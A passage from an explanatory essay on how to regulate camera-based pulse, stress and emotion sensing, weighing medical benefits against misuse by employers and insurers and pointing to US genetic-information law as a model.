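Those who would restrict only harmful uses reply that the capability is too basic to contain and that a ban would sacrifice valuable uses. The POS method, which extracts a pulse from three colour curves, takes a few lines of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues list detecting sleep apnoea, opioid overdoses and cardiac arrest among the medical uses of contact-free sensing. A rule that allowed such sensing only with a person's active cooperation would forbid the overdose alarm, because someone who has stopped breathing can't cooperate.

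Tight limits on sharing face videos would also slow the correction of errors on dark skin, because that requires more recordings of dark-skinned people. About five billion people own phones, according to Teasley and Poh, so phones might bring heart monitoring to many who will never buy a wearable. How much illness this would prevent is unknown, because Google tested accuracy but not whether its users became healthier.

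The disagreement narrows if we consider one inference at a time. Medicine has little need for a lie detector, so patients would lose almost nothing from a ban on software that judges honesty, but they would lose a good deal from a ban on camera pulse readings. Stress is a harder case because employers could misuse a stress score, but a person with an anxiety disorder or a researcher who studies autism might want one. For stress, rules about who may demand or receive the score make more sense than rules about the software.

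Critics of emotion recognition also disagree about why it is wrong, which affects whether their objections would still hold if the technology became more accurate. Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University, told The Globe and Mail that nobody can tell what a person feels by looking at their face, and that "it just does not work". Shazeda Ahmed, who co-wrote ARTICLE 19's study of the Chinese market, wanted an outright ban to avoid the argument that better accuracy would make the technology acceptable, saying "it would still be terrible".

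Better software would weaken McStay's objection but not Ahmed's, as the insurance scan shows. NuraLogix's representative told InsuranceNewsNet that the scan reduces fraud because applicants can't lie about their health. A more accurate scan could reveal more to an insurer about conditions the applicant chose not to mention or didn't know about. The scan would pass a validation rule once its errors were small enough.

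US law on genetic tests offers a different model. Since 2008 it has barred health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, and employers from using it to hire or fire, however accurate the test. Doctors can still order the tests, and laboratories can still improve them. The law doesn't cover life insurers, which may still ask for genetic information.
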